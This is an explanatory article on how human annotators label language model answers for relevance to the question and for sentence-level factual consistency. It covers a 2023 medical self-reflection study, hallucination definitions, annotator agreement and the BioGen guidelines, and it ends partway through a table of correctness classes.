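# How People Label the Answers of Language Models: Relevance to the Question, Sentence-Level Factual Consistency and Annotator Agreement

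## The task: a question, an answer and a reference

In human evaluation of language models, people read what a model has written and label it according to written instructions. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and it is often used to answer questions. Researchers collect labels for the answers to find out how often and in what ways a model goes wrong, and to test the automatic measures they would like to use instead of people.

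The query is the question put to the model. An annotator is a person who assigns labels by following instructions. The reference is whatever the annotator checks the answer against, such as a paragraph, an answer key or a set of websites. An item is anything that receives a label, which may be a whole answer or a single sentence. A judgement is one annotator's label for one item.

Suppose someone asks a model whether the town library is open on Sundays. The reference is the notice on the library door. According to the notice, the building on Market Square dates from 1908, and the library opens from nine to five, Monday to Saturday, and closes on Sundays. A model might give any of these answers:

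| Answer | Addresses the query? | Agrees with the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| "The library building dates from 1908. It stands on Market Square." | No | Yes |
| "Yes, the library opens on Sundays. Its Sunday hours are ten to four." | Yes | No |
| "No, the library closes on Sundays. It opens again on Monday at nine." | Yes | Yes |
| "The library building dates from 1950. It stands on Station Road." | No | No |

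If three annotators label each of four answers as a whole, they make 12 judgements. Labelling each of the eight sentences in those answers adds 24 more.

The answer about 1908 is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to return a book on Sunday. That person needs the Sunday hours, and the answer that gives them is false.

### Why one score is not enough

If the only labels are right and wrong, both of those answers are wrong, and a model that always wandered off the subject would get the same score as one that always invented opening hours. Yet the two faults need different fixes and do different harm. A reader who gets the building's history notices at once and asks again, but a reader who gets invented hours finds out only on arriving when the building is closed. A scale from one to five would not help much, because each annotator would have to decide privately how many points to deduct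 for a missed question and how many for a false sentence, and nobody could recover that decision from the total.

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations published between 2019 and 2024. In one extreme case, the definition gave the same score to a text with a single incorrect detail and to gibberish.

A combined score can hide differences in where models fail. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images. A machine judge, meaning a language model that assigns labels in place of a person, gave each response two verdicts. The first, coverage, was whether the response contained the essential facts that a human writer had listed for that question. The second was whether it was free of contradictions with the list, the image or common knowledge. A response counted as accurate only if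 it passed both. Gemini 3 Pro reached 46.1% accuracy and GPT-5 reached 44.1%, a difference within the margin of error. But Gemini 3 Pro did better on coverage (68.4% against 59.9%), and GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 57.3%), which the accuracy scores alone don't show. The example is not an exact match for the library case, because coverage requires more than addressing the query.

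Scoring only the facts also lets a model avoid false statements by saying very little. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a request, and required the document to support every claim in the response. In one example, the request is for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This is consistent with the company's report but gives no reasons. The team therefore had machine judges decide separately whether each response addressed the request, and counted those that did not as inaccurate. Scores fell by 1–5%, and the model in first place dropped to second. A response failed this check only if all three judges rejected it, so the figure covers only the most obvious cases.

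Annotators judge relevance for the whole answer because a sentence can be useful there without answering the question by itself. "It opens again on Monday at nine" does not tell anyone about Sunday, but it is a sensible part of an answer that does, and an annotator who judged its relevance alone would mark it down for no good reason. They judge truth for each sentence because it can change from one sentence to the next. One of the examples of Cheng and colleagues is a long description of a mural that covers all four essential facts but puts the artist's signature in white letters inside the painting, when it is in black letters below it. A label for the whole response can record only that it contains an error, while sentence labels show where the error is and how much of the response is sound. To check its contradiction judge against people, the same team had annotators go through the responses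 sentence by sentence.

Relevance to the question, usually called query consistency, is whether an answer as a whole responds to the query. Fact consistency is whether the reference supports a sentence. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023) used this division for medical answers in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*, with one set of labels for answers and another for sentences.

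### Faithfulness, factuality and "hallucination"

To judge "fact consistency", the annotator checks whether the answer agrees with the reference. Suppose the library began to open on Sundays last month and nobody changed the notice. The answer "No, the library closes on Sundays" then agrees with the notice but is false, while "Yes, the library opens on Sundays" is true but contradicts the notice. Agreement with a given text is called faithfulness, and agreement with the world is called factuality. A check against a reference measures factuality only as far as the reference is correct and up to date.

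*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) examined one-sentence news summaries generated by the systems of the time. More than 70% of the summaries either distorted something in the article or added something that a reader could not infer from it. Over 90% of the additions were also false. The rest were true but not supported by the article, and a labelling scheme has to specify whether such statements count as errors.

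Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it first meant a machine translation unrelated to its source text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any passage that the source document didn't support, whether or not the passage was true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false statements about the world. In an example from the same paper, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

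Two broad surveys, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), accept both uses of the word and distinguish factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination. The 2023 survey also counts failure to follow instructions as faithfulness hallucination, for example when a user asks for a question to be translated and the model answers it instead. Similarly, the benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) applies the label "faithfulness hallucination" to answers based on a misreading of the question. Because "hallucination" then also covers failures of query consistency, a single "hallucination rate" can combine the failures that the two questions were meant to separate.

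*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as text that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats factuality as a different problem. Under this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date, rather than hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. But a model hallucinates if it reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, is asked where they took place according to the document, and answers "Paris". The distinction is clear in principle but hard for annotators to apply, because they cannot look through a model's training data. *HalluLens* itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data.

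Researchers disagree on whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident error should count, because an admission of doubt warns the reader. They surveyed 24 first authors of papers on the subject. All but one agreed that confident errors and admissions of doubt should be kept apart, and four reported having done so in their own work. Under the instructions for *HalluScore*, a cautious answer is likewise not a hallucination, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations, counts a refusal to answer as one.

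### Why people do the labelling

Reading answers is slow and costs money. A computer can compare an answer with a correct one instead, but the simple methods compare words, not meanings. The best-known family of such measures is ROUGE, which researchers designed for judging summaries. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates what share of each text the series makes up. The score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the two shares.

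If the reference is "The library is closed on Sundays", the false answer "The library is open on Sundays" shares five of its six words, in order, and scores 5/6, or about 0.83. The correct answer "No, it shuts that day" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. Some studies treat any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination, so they would label the correct answer a hallucination but not the false one.

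Both errors occur in practice. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Ji and colleagues cite the finding that a summary can contain much invented material and still get a high ROUGE score, and they warn that overlap measures often fail to tell wrong answers from right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* mostly documents the opposite error. Three annotators labelled 200 short answers from one model. ROUGE flagged about 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but about 60% of the answers it flagged were not wrong by the human labels. One passage of the paper describes the reverse pattern, but the abstract and results table support the pattern given here. Agreement with the human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for a machine judge, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so the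 gap on ordinary answers may well be smaller.

Machine judges do much better than word counts, and their use has spread quickly. Schmidtová and colleagues found one paper on hallucination that used them in 2023 and 40 in 2024. A judge's own output doesn't show whether it works on a given task, so researchers usually compare its labels with people's. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven wordings of the instructions for their judges on 402 responses that already had human-checked labels. With one wording, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about 95% of the responses that it should have rejected as ungrounded. With the best wording, it still accepted about 56%.

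Newer machine judges agree more closely with people, though how closely depends on the comparison. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three machine judges with two annotators, who each labelled a separate sample of about 100 claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with the other on 94.1%. Because the samples were different, the gap may come from the claims, the annotators or both. The two annotators had also labelled 49 claims in common and agreed on 87.8% of them.

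### What a scheme has to settle

People do not always give the same answer the same label, even when they have the same instructions. Some of the disagreement comes from choices that the designers of a labeling scheme either make in advance or leave to each annotator.

Researchers have to choose the labels and define the boundaries between them. For example, they must decide whether "It may be closed on Sundays" addresses the question, and how to label "The café serves soup" when the library's notice doesn't mention a café. They also have to decide whether the reference is the notice alone or includes the library's website, and if it includes both, which to follow when they differ. They have to choose the unit that receives a label, because a single sentence such as "The library dates from 1908 and opens on Sundays" can combine a true claim with a false one. They have to decide who the annotators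 will be, how many will see each item and what they need to know beforehand, since a librarian and a passer-by may read the notice differently. They also need to measure agreement by having several annotators label the same items independently and calculating how closely the labels match, often with a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha.

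## The two-level scheme used on medical answers in 2023

Ji and colleagues, six researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wanted to reduce the number of false and irrelevant answers that language models give to medical questions. They had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers, and they needed people to judge whether the rewritten answers were better. They released the study in October 2023, and it appeared in conference proceedings that December under a slightly different title, *Towards Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Self Reflection*.

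The team first sorted faulty answers into three categories. To test the rewriting method, it then wrote six labels for paid annotators to apply, three to whole answers and three to sentences.

### The error analysis of 250 answers

The researchers asked five models questions from five medical datasets. Vicuna, Alpaca-LoRA and ChatGPT were general-purpose models, while MedAlpaca and Robin-medical had received extra training on medical text. All five are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The researchers analysed 250 of the answers and divided the faulty ones into three categories.

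Fact inconsistency meant that an answer gave information "inconsistent or in conflict with the fact". In the published example, someone asks whether Noonan syndrome, a genetic disorder, is inherited. The model replies that it is not and that the mutation occurs sporadically. According to the reference answer, each child of a person with the syndrome has a 50% chance of inheriting it.

Query inconsistency covered answers that were unrelated to the question or made no sense. In one example, the question was whether people in their eighties benefit from repeat heart operations, and the model responded with advice on taking vitamin C to stop smoking.

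Tangentiality covered answers that stayed on topic but did not directly address the question. In the example, the question is whether c-Kit, a protein that helps cancer cells grow, might be a target for treating uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. The model described uveal melanoma as a rare tumour that often damages sight and mentioned a different protein, but did not explain what c-Kit does. The reference answer is yes, because the tumour produces a lot of c-Kit.

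The same answer also wrongly calls uveal melanoma a muscle tumour, though it grows from pigment cells. The answer has two faults, but the published table lists it only under tangentiality. The team later introduced separate labels for answers and sentences, which can record both faults.

Ji and colleagues suggested that fact inconsistency comes from a failure to recall the relevant knowledge, and tangentiality from a failure to reason further with knowledge that the model had. These are guesses based on the finished answers, because the team did not examine how the models produced them. The team did look at the rarity of the subject as a possible cause. For 100 answers from the general-purpose models, it checked how often the main term in the question, usually the name of a disease, occurs in printed books. Questions with good answers had more common terms, on average, than questions with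 each kind of faulty answer. The researchers treat this result as preliminary and in need of more work.

The 2023 scheme counted fact inconsistency and query inconsistency as hallucination, but not tangentiality. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024), a review of ways to reduce hallucination, lists all three in its section on what hallucination means and describes fact inconsistency as the most common form. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucination into seven categories, including invented citations, unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. Tangentiality is not one of the seven, although an answer that misses the question might count as a failure to follow instructions.

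### The method that the labels had to test

The rewriting method works in three steps:

1. The model writes down background knowledge about the question, and an automatic scorer rates how factual it is. If the rating is too low, the model sees the rating and tries again.
2. The model answers the question from that knowledge. A program called CTRLEval scores how consistent the answer is with the knowledge, and a low score leads to another rewrite.
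3. A third program turns the question and the answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the lists. If they are not similar enough, the whole process starts again, up to a limit of three rounds.

The third step is meant to catch answers that don't address the question. But a tangential answer may well pass a similarity test, because it is about the same subject as the question.

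One of the published before-and-after examples has a similar problem. The question is whether hormones explain why males and females respond differently to injury and severe blood loss. Vicuna's direct answer opened with "Dear Nadine" and thanks for her letter, then moved on to anxiety in male rats. Its answer after the rewriting process was that the topic is complex and that the sexes may differ in blood pressure, organ function and hormone levels. Ji and colleagues describe this kind of answer as directly addressing the question. It is an improvement, but the printed part doesn't address whether hormones are responsible, and an annotator could reasonably call it tangential.

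The team also scored the answers automatically. One measure was CTRLEval, but the method uses CTRLEval to decide when to rewrite, so a better score afterwards is weak evidence of improvement. MedNLI is more informative because the method doesn't use it for rewriting. In MedNLI, a language model trained on biomedical text decides whether an answer or sentence agrees with the context or reference answer (1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). On the questions the annotators later worked on, ChatGPT's sentence-level MedNLI score rose from 0.42 to 0.66 and Vicuna's from 0.59 to 0.63.

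Any such comparison depends on the reference answers, and some were poor. In one of the five datasets, the reference answer to "Do Zolmitriptan 5mg tablets contain gluten?" describes the tablets' strengths, colours and coating. The part that Ji and colleagues quote does not mention gluten, so it is tangential by their definition.

### The six labels

Annotators chose one of three labels for each answer and one of three for each sentence. The definitions in the study are short:

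| Item | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Query-Inconsistent | It "provides information unrelated to the query or is non-sensical and meaningless" |
| Answer | Tangential | It "provides information related to the question but doesn't directly address the question" |
| Answer | Entailed | It "directly addresses the question" |
| Sentence | Fact-Inconsistent | It "contradicts or cannot be verified by the reference contexts or websites" |
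| Sentence | Fact-Consistent | It "is supported by the given contexts or websites" |
| Sentence | Generic | It "has no statement to judge" |

Under these labels, the answer "Noonan syndrome is not inherited" is Entailed, because it directly addresses the question, while its one sentence is Fact-Inconsistent.

The label "entailed" is confusing because it applies to answers regardless of whether they are true. In logic, one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and MedNLI uses the word in roughly that sense, for agreement with a reference.

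In the error analysis, "fact-inconsistent" meant conflicting with fact, but the instructions for annotators also applied it to sentences that the sources neither support nor contradict, some of which may be true. An earlier review with the same first author, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, had distinguished the two cases. In its example, an article reports that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts the article, while one that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine makes a claim that can't be checked against it. Under the 2023 scheme, both sentences would be labeled Fact-Inconsistent.

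MedNLI also distinguished contradiction from lack of support, using −1 for a contradiction and 0 for a text that neither agreed nor conflicted. The human labels put both cases under Fact-Inconsistent, so the published figures cannot show how many of those sentences were false and how many merely lacked support.

### What the annotators saw and what they earned

The team used only one of its five datasets for the human evaluation. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of medical research articles whose titles are questions. One question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. Each question comes with a context, which is the article's abstract without its conclusion. The conclusion serves as the reference answer, and the dataset also has a one-word answer of yes, no or maybe.

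The context is hard to use without the conclusion. In the statin example, the context gives the rates of atrial fibrillation, 16% among patients who took statins and 33% among those who did not, and the reader has to work out that the answer is yes. Jin and colleagues examined 200 of the questions and found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities. The two people who labelled the dataset were training to be doctors, but a single human still answered only 78.0% of the questions correctly. Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.2%.

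Ji and colleagues randomly selected 100 of Vicuna's answers to these questions, 50 that the model had given directly and 50 that it had produced with the rewriting method. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged each answer. Workers needed at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more, and had to be in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom or the United States. These rules favour careful, experienced workers but do not require any medical training.

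The annotators checked sentences against the PubMedQA context, which is an abstract. The team also retrieved a related paragraph from a collection of Wikipedia texts on more than 6,000 medical terms, and asked annotators to search WikiDoc, a medical encyclopedia that health professionals use.

Ji and colleagues report a cost of $0.15 per answer for the relevance label and $0.30 per sentence for the fact label. They do not specify whether each annotator was paid these amounts or whether the amounts covered all three judgements. If each annotator was paid the full amount, the relevance labels for 50 answers cost $22.50.

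The published account leaves out several other details:

- The results include ChatGPT, but the account of how the team selected answers covers only Vicuna.
- The direct and rewritten answers may or may not have been responses to the same questions.
- There is no figure for the number of sentences that the annotators judged.
- The team does not mention hiding from annotators which answers were rewritten.

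The individual judgements would settle some of this, but the instructions in the team's code repository, *Self Reflection Medical*, do not mention any data from the annotators. They explain how to generate the answers and calculate the automatic scores.

### The results

These are the published percentages for whole answers:

| Model and method | Query-Inconsistent | Tangential | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
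| Vicuna, direct | 0.67% | 6.04% | 93.29% |
| Vicuna, rewritten | 0.00% | 2.00% | 98.00% |
| ChatGPT, direct | 0.00% | 18.00% | 82.00% |
| ChatGPT, rewritten | 0.00% | 17.33% | 82.67% |

And these are the percentages for sentences:

| Model and method | Fact-Inconsistent | Fact-Consistent | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, direct | 8.69% | 78.07% | 13.24% |
| Vicuna, rewritten | 7.38% | 76.96% | 15.66% |
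| ChatGPT, direct | 8.06% | 65.62% | 25.32% |
| ChatGPT, rewritten | 6.33% | 77.80% | 15.87% |

The row for ChatGPT's direct answers adds up to 99.00%, and the other three rows add up to 100%. One figure in that row is probably a misprint, but the table doesn't show which.

Almost every answer-level fault was tangentiality, the category the team did not count as hallucination. A hallucination rate under the team's definition would therefore leave out nearly all the cases in which these two models did not address the question.

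Ji and colleagues also report agreement between the annotators, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha was above 0.8 for the answer labels and above 0.7 for the sentence labels, both of which the team calls high. They do not give exact values or say which model's answers the figures cover. When almost all answers get the same label, as Vicuna's did, alpha depends on a few judgements.

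The team concludes that its method reduced query inconsistency, tangentiality and fact inconsistency in both models. But it could not have reduced query inconsistency in ChatGPT, where the rate was zero both before and after the rewriting. Converting the percentages back into numbers of judgements helps show how large the other changes were.

### From percentages to counts

The team apparently pooled all 150 judgements, three for each of the 50 answers, and calculated the share that went to each label. The first table includes a figure of 0.67%, which is one judgement in 150. If each answer had been given a single label, for instance by majority vote, it would count for 2%, and every percentage in the table would be an even whole number.

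The other figures fit this reading:

| Model and method | Query-Inconsistent | Tangential | Entailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, direct | 1 | 9 | 139 | 149 |
| Vicuna, rewritten | 0 | 3 | 147 | 150 |
| ChatGPT, direct | 0 | 27 | 123 | 150 |
| ChatGPT, rewritten | 0 | 26 | 124 | 150 |

The 6.04% in the first row fits nine out of 149 judgements, since nine out of 150 would be 6.00%. Perhaps one judgement was missing or unusable. Ji and colleagues do not publish these counts, so they are reconstructed here. For ChatGPT, they also rest on the assumption that the team used 50 answers and three annotators, as it did for Vicuna.

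If the reconstruction is right, ChatGPT's fall in tangentiality from 18.00% to 17.33% is a difference of one judgement, from 27 to 26. The number of tangential answers could have stayed the same. For example, nine answers that all three annotators called tangential would give 27 judgements, and if one annotator disagreed about one of those answers, there would be 26. The table is therefore no evidence that the method made ChatGPT's answers more relevant. The fall in Vicuna's query inconsistency, from 0.67% to zero, is also a difference of one judgement.

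Vicuna's drop in tangentiality is larger, from nine judgements to three. But the three judgements of each answer are not independent, because an answer that one annotator finds tangential will probably seem tangential to the other two. Nine judgements could come from as few as three answers, and three from one. The high agreement that the team reports makes numbers close to these likely, so the number of tangential answers may have fallen from three in 50 to one in 50. If four tangential answers were split at random between two groups of 50, the split would be at least as uneven as three to one about 62% of the time. The method may have helped Vicuna, but the sample is too small to show that it did.

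The same reconstruction does not work for sentences, because the number of sentences is unknown and many totals would fit. The size of the changes can still be estimated. If answers averaged five sentences, each row would cover 750 judgements. Vicuna's fall in Fact-Inconsistent sentences, from 8.69% to 7.38%, would then be about ten judgements, or three or four sentences if the annotators agreed.

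Vicuna's share of Fact-Consistent sentences also fell slightly, while its Generic share rose from 13.24% to 15.66%. Part of the drop in errors may therefore come from the increase in sentences that contained no statement. That increase doesn't explain the whole drop, because the error rate among sentences that did contain a statement also fell, from 10.0% to 8.8%.

The biggest change in either table is in ChatGPT's sentences. The Fact-Consistent share rose by about 12 percentage points, or about 11 if the missing percentage point belongs to that category, and the Generic share fell by more than nine. This is the best evidence in the human evaluation that rewriting made a difference. The change mostly reflects ChatGPT replacing generic sentences with supported ones, since the Fact-Inconsistent share fell by less than two points.

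A later test of self-correction in medicine had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) had two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and its smaller version, review their own reasoning on multiple-choice questions. On PubMedQA, the larger model's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0% and the smaller one's from 71.6% to 69.6%. On another set of medical questions, both models gained about one percentage point. The test differed from the 2023 experiment because the models did not go through the same cycle of scoring and rewriting, and because multiple-choice accuracy does not measure whether a written answer is tangential or contains unsupported sentences.

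## Labelling the whole answer: unrelated, tangential or direct

The 2023 definitions of Query-Inconsistent, Tangential and Entailed don't cover partial answers, refusals or answers that mix direct and unrelated material. Annotators can still apply them in a fixed order:

1. Decide what would count as an answer. A question that starts with "does" calls for a yes, a no or a statement that the evidence doesn't settle it. A question about which drug to take calls for the name of a drug.
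2. Check whether the answer is about that subject. If it isn't, or if it makes no sense, the label is Query-Inconsistent.
3. Check whether the answer supplies what the first step called for. If it does, the label is Entailed. If it supplies only related information, the label is Tangential.

Annotators should take the first step before they read the answer, because a fluent answer can change how they understand the question. Someone who reads the paragraph about uveal melanoma first may think the question was about uveal melanoma in general, when it was about c-Kit as a target for treatment.

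### Why the second boundary is harder

Anyone can see that advice on vitamin C and smoking is not about heart operations in people in their eighties, but it takes more knowledge to see that the melanoma answer doesn't answer the question. It names the right cancer and the protein GATA3, so a reader who doesn't know that GATA3 and c-Kit are different proteins could easily accept it.

Almost all the answer-level faults that Ji and colleagues reported were at this second boundary. This shows that such answers are common, but agreement between annotators is better evidence of how hard they are to label. In *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025) took 40 medical questions with 30 answers each and had at least three clinicians judge whether each answer directly answered its question. On average, 90% of the clinicians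 agreed with the majority when it said yes, and 76% when it said no.

If every answer had exactly three judges, the lowest possible agreement would be 67%, from a two-to-one vote. The averages would then mean that the clinicians were unanimous about 71% of the answers they accepted but only 28% of those they rejected. Part of the gap may be because rejections were rare, since a few stray votes shift the average more in a small group. The rejected answers include both unrelated and tangential ones, but unrelated answers should be easy to reject, so most of the split votes were probably about tangential ones.

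### Six answers to one question

The PubMedQA question about statins and atrial fibrillation after heart bypass surgery is a useful test case. The correct answer is yes (16% with statins, 33% without). Here are six invented answers, with the labels that fit them under the 2023 definitions:

| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "Yes. Patients who take statins before the operation get less atrial fibrillation." | Entailed |
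| "Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can follow bypass surgery. Statins lower cholesterol." | Tangential |
| "Of the patients who took statins, 16% developed atrial fibrillation." | Probably Tangential, but there is no rule for partial answers |
| "The evidence on this is unclear." | Probably Entailed |
| "I can't give medical advice. Please ask your doctor." | None |
| "Yes, it does. Taking vitamin C can help smokers quit." | Entailed and Query-Inconsistent both fit |

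The 16% figure is half of a comparison, so a reader can't tell from it whether statins help. If the answer also gave the 33% figure, the reader could work out the verdict without the answer stating it. One annotator might then choose Tangential because the verdict isn't stated, while another might choose Entailed because it is implied. The phrase "directly addresses the question" doesn't settle which label is right. A rule could, for example by accepting any answer that lets a reader tell yes from no without outside knowledge.

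"The evidence on this is unclear" counts as a verdict in PubMedQA, which accepts "maybe". It is the wrong verdict here, but annotators mark that error in the sentence labels. In a similar example from Ji and colleagues, the question is whether the shape of a blockage in a neck artery can show if it is a loose clot or a fatty deposit. ChatGPT replied that it "couldn't find any evidence" for this, which they describe as a negative answer. That suggests they would treat a report of missing evidence as addressing the question, though they don't publish a label for the reply. "I'm not sure" is closer to a refusal, because it describes the model's knowledge and not the state of research.

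The refusal fits none of the labels, because it isn't nonsense and provides no information, related or unrelated. An annotator forced to choose might pick Tangential because the reply is at least about medicine, or Query-Inconsistent because it is useless. Only Query-Inconsistent answers count as hallucination, so two annotators who choose differently could report different hallucination rates for a model that refuses often. A separate label for refusals would avoid this.

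The answer that ends with vitamin C fits two definitions at once. The designers of a scheme could tell annotators to judge an answer by its best part, its worst part or its longest part. GPT-4's answer to the question about blocked arteries was also mixed. According to Ji and colleagues, it suggested that shape could help and then moved on to material unrelated to shape. They still present it as an improvement on ChatGPT's reply, and that judgment would fit a rule based on the best part. Under such a rule, however, a model could get the label Entailed every time by writing "yes" followed by a page of irrelevant text.

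### Direct answers that are false

As with the Noonan syndrome answer, a false answer can be Entailed. Another question in the 2023 study was whether carbon dioxide in the breath of extremely small newborn babies is a good guide to the level in their blood. Vicuna's direct answer was that it "may not be a reliable indicator". After the rewriting process, the model answered that the two measurements are positively correlated, which agrees with the reference. Only the second answer is right, but both address the question, so both should be Entailed, and a comparison of relevance labels would show no improvement.

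Annotators who know the correct answer may find it hard to label a false one as direct. It can help to ask whether the person would know what they wanted to know if everything in the answer were true. They would with both answers about the babies, but not with the cholesterol answer, however accurate its background information is.

Support also has to be judged separately from relevance. The rating instructions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) require people who judge whether a source supports a response to ignore how relevant the response is to the query, so a response that only partly answers the question can get full marks for support.

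### The BioGen guidelines

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) sets shared tasks for research teams. In its BioGen task, systems answer medical questions and cite research abstracts as evidence. Under TREC BioGen's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, annotators first decide whether the whole text "directly answers the question". If it doesn't, they select no and move to the next answer. If it does, they continue with the sentences:

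- They check whether a healthcare professional could understand the sentence on its own. If not, perhaps because of an unclear pronoun, they skip it.
- They mark each assertion, meaning a statement of a single fact. Definitions of medical terms, questions to the user and the model's statements about itself don't count.
- They compare each assertion with each abstract that the sentence cites. The abstract may support it, contradict it, be neutral (on the topic but no help either way) or be irrelevant.
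- They label each assertion required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate.

An assertion is required if the answer would be incomplete without it. An assertion may be unnecessary because it is trivial, overloads the reader, only advises seeing a health professional or is irrelevant, for example if it describes the causes of a disease when the question is about treatments. In that last case, a single assertion is tangential to the question. A borderline assertion is good to know but not needed, such as one about an experimental treatment when the question is about established ones.

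Inappropriate assertions may harm the patient, and the examples include unverified claims, such as that ivermectin treats COVID-19. This label doesn't fit well among relevance labels because it is about harm and evidence. An annotator who uses it can't also record whether the dangerous claim was relevant.

The scheme handles the vitamin C answer well, because the answer passes the first check and its advice about smoking counts as unnecessary. But the scheme gives less detail about failures than the 2023 labels do. Annotators label the cholesterol answer, the refusal and an answer about a different disease all as "no", and never assess their individual sentences.

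The results in *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024) also used a looser standard than the instructions. An answer was acceptable if it answered the question "at least partially", rather than "directly". The instructions for annotators in *CLEV* (2025), a study of evaluation by voting among language models, are much stricter. Under them, a partial answer that omits essential information is incorrect, even if everything in it is accurate. The answer with only the 16% figure could pass in BioGen but would fail in *CLEV*.

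Under the looser standard, 23 of the 30 sets of answers in 2024 had acceptance rates above 90%. The assertion labels separated the systems better. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* that one system gave an acceptable answer to all 30 questions in 2025, but that on average only 49% of the sentences in its answers were required and 36% were unnecessary.

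Low scores on the sentence measure can be misleading because they seem to include the effect of the first check. In 2024, a set of answers called webis-3 had one of the lowest shares of required sentences, 53%, and the lowest acceptance rate, 60%. Its shares of required, unnecessary and harmful sentences add up to only 59%, and the totals for the other sets with low acceptance rates also fall just short of their acceptance rates. This would happen if rejected answers, whose sentences nobody labelled, counted as zero in the averages. If so, about 88% of the sentences in the accepted webis-3 answers were required, and the system's low score came mainly from often failing to answer the question rather than from padding.

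Clinicians agreed less on the assertion labels than on the whole-answer question. In the 2025 dataset, which used the same scheme, Gupta and colleagues report that when the winning label was "required", an average of 72% of annotators chose it. The average was 51% for "inappropriate", 48% for "unnecessary" and 47% for "borderline". These figures are low, but they are not directly comparable with the 90% and 76% for whole answers, because votes spread out more across four labels than across two. One published example of an unnecessary assertion is "However, these effects are generally not clinically significant", from an answer about the side effects of formoterol, a drug for lung disease. A patient worried about side effects might well call it required.

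### Questions with several conditions

Unlike yes/no questions, many questions have several parts that an answer must address. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses the term "intent hallucination" for answers that leave out part of a query or respond to something that wasn't in it. In the example of omission, someone asks for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o's answer includes Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. In the example of misinterpretation, someone asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model summarizes an article it has invented.

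The 2023 labels are a poor fit for the list of explorers, which is on topic and the kind of answer the person wanted but has one entry that doesn't meet the conditions. Hao and colleagues replace the single label with a score. A language model splits the query into conditions and sorts them into mandatory, important and optional groups, each with its own weight. The score is the total weight of the conditions that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the conditions and multiplied by 10. If each mandatory condition has a weight of 3 and each important one a weight of 2, an answer that meets two mandatory conditions but misses one important condition scores 10 × 6/8, or 7.5. The team treats scores of 7 to 8 as partial satisfaction.

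To test the score, the researchers had people grade 1,000 answers. The average squared difference from the human grades was 0.50 for their score and 4.72 for a language model that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. The comparison favours their method because the people also had to grade condition by condition. The result shows that a model can apply this procedure much as people do, but not that people would give the same grades if they judged in their own way.

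The explorer example also shows that annotators cannot always judge relevance separately from truth. An annotator has to know where Magellan was born to decide whether he meets the condition "Spanish". Whether he meets the condition about sailing around the world is also a factual question, because he died before his expedition completed the voyage. For such questions, designers can either let annotators look up facts while they judge relevance or have them check only that the answer has the right form, here three names presented as Spanish explorers. The second option keeps the two judgements separate but leaves every error about the conditions to the fact check.

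### Eight classes of correctness

Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, combine relevance, completeness and truth in one list, which they use for a dataset called CAP-Correctness. Annotators compare the answer with a reference answer and choose one of eight classes, which run roughly from best to worst:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact | Same as the reference answer |
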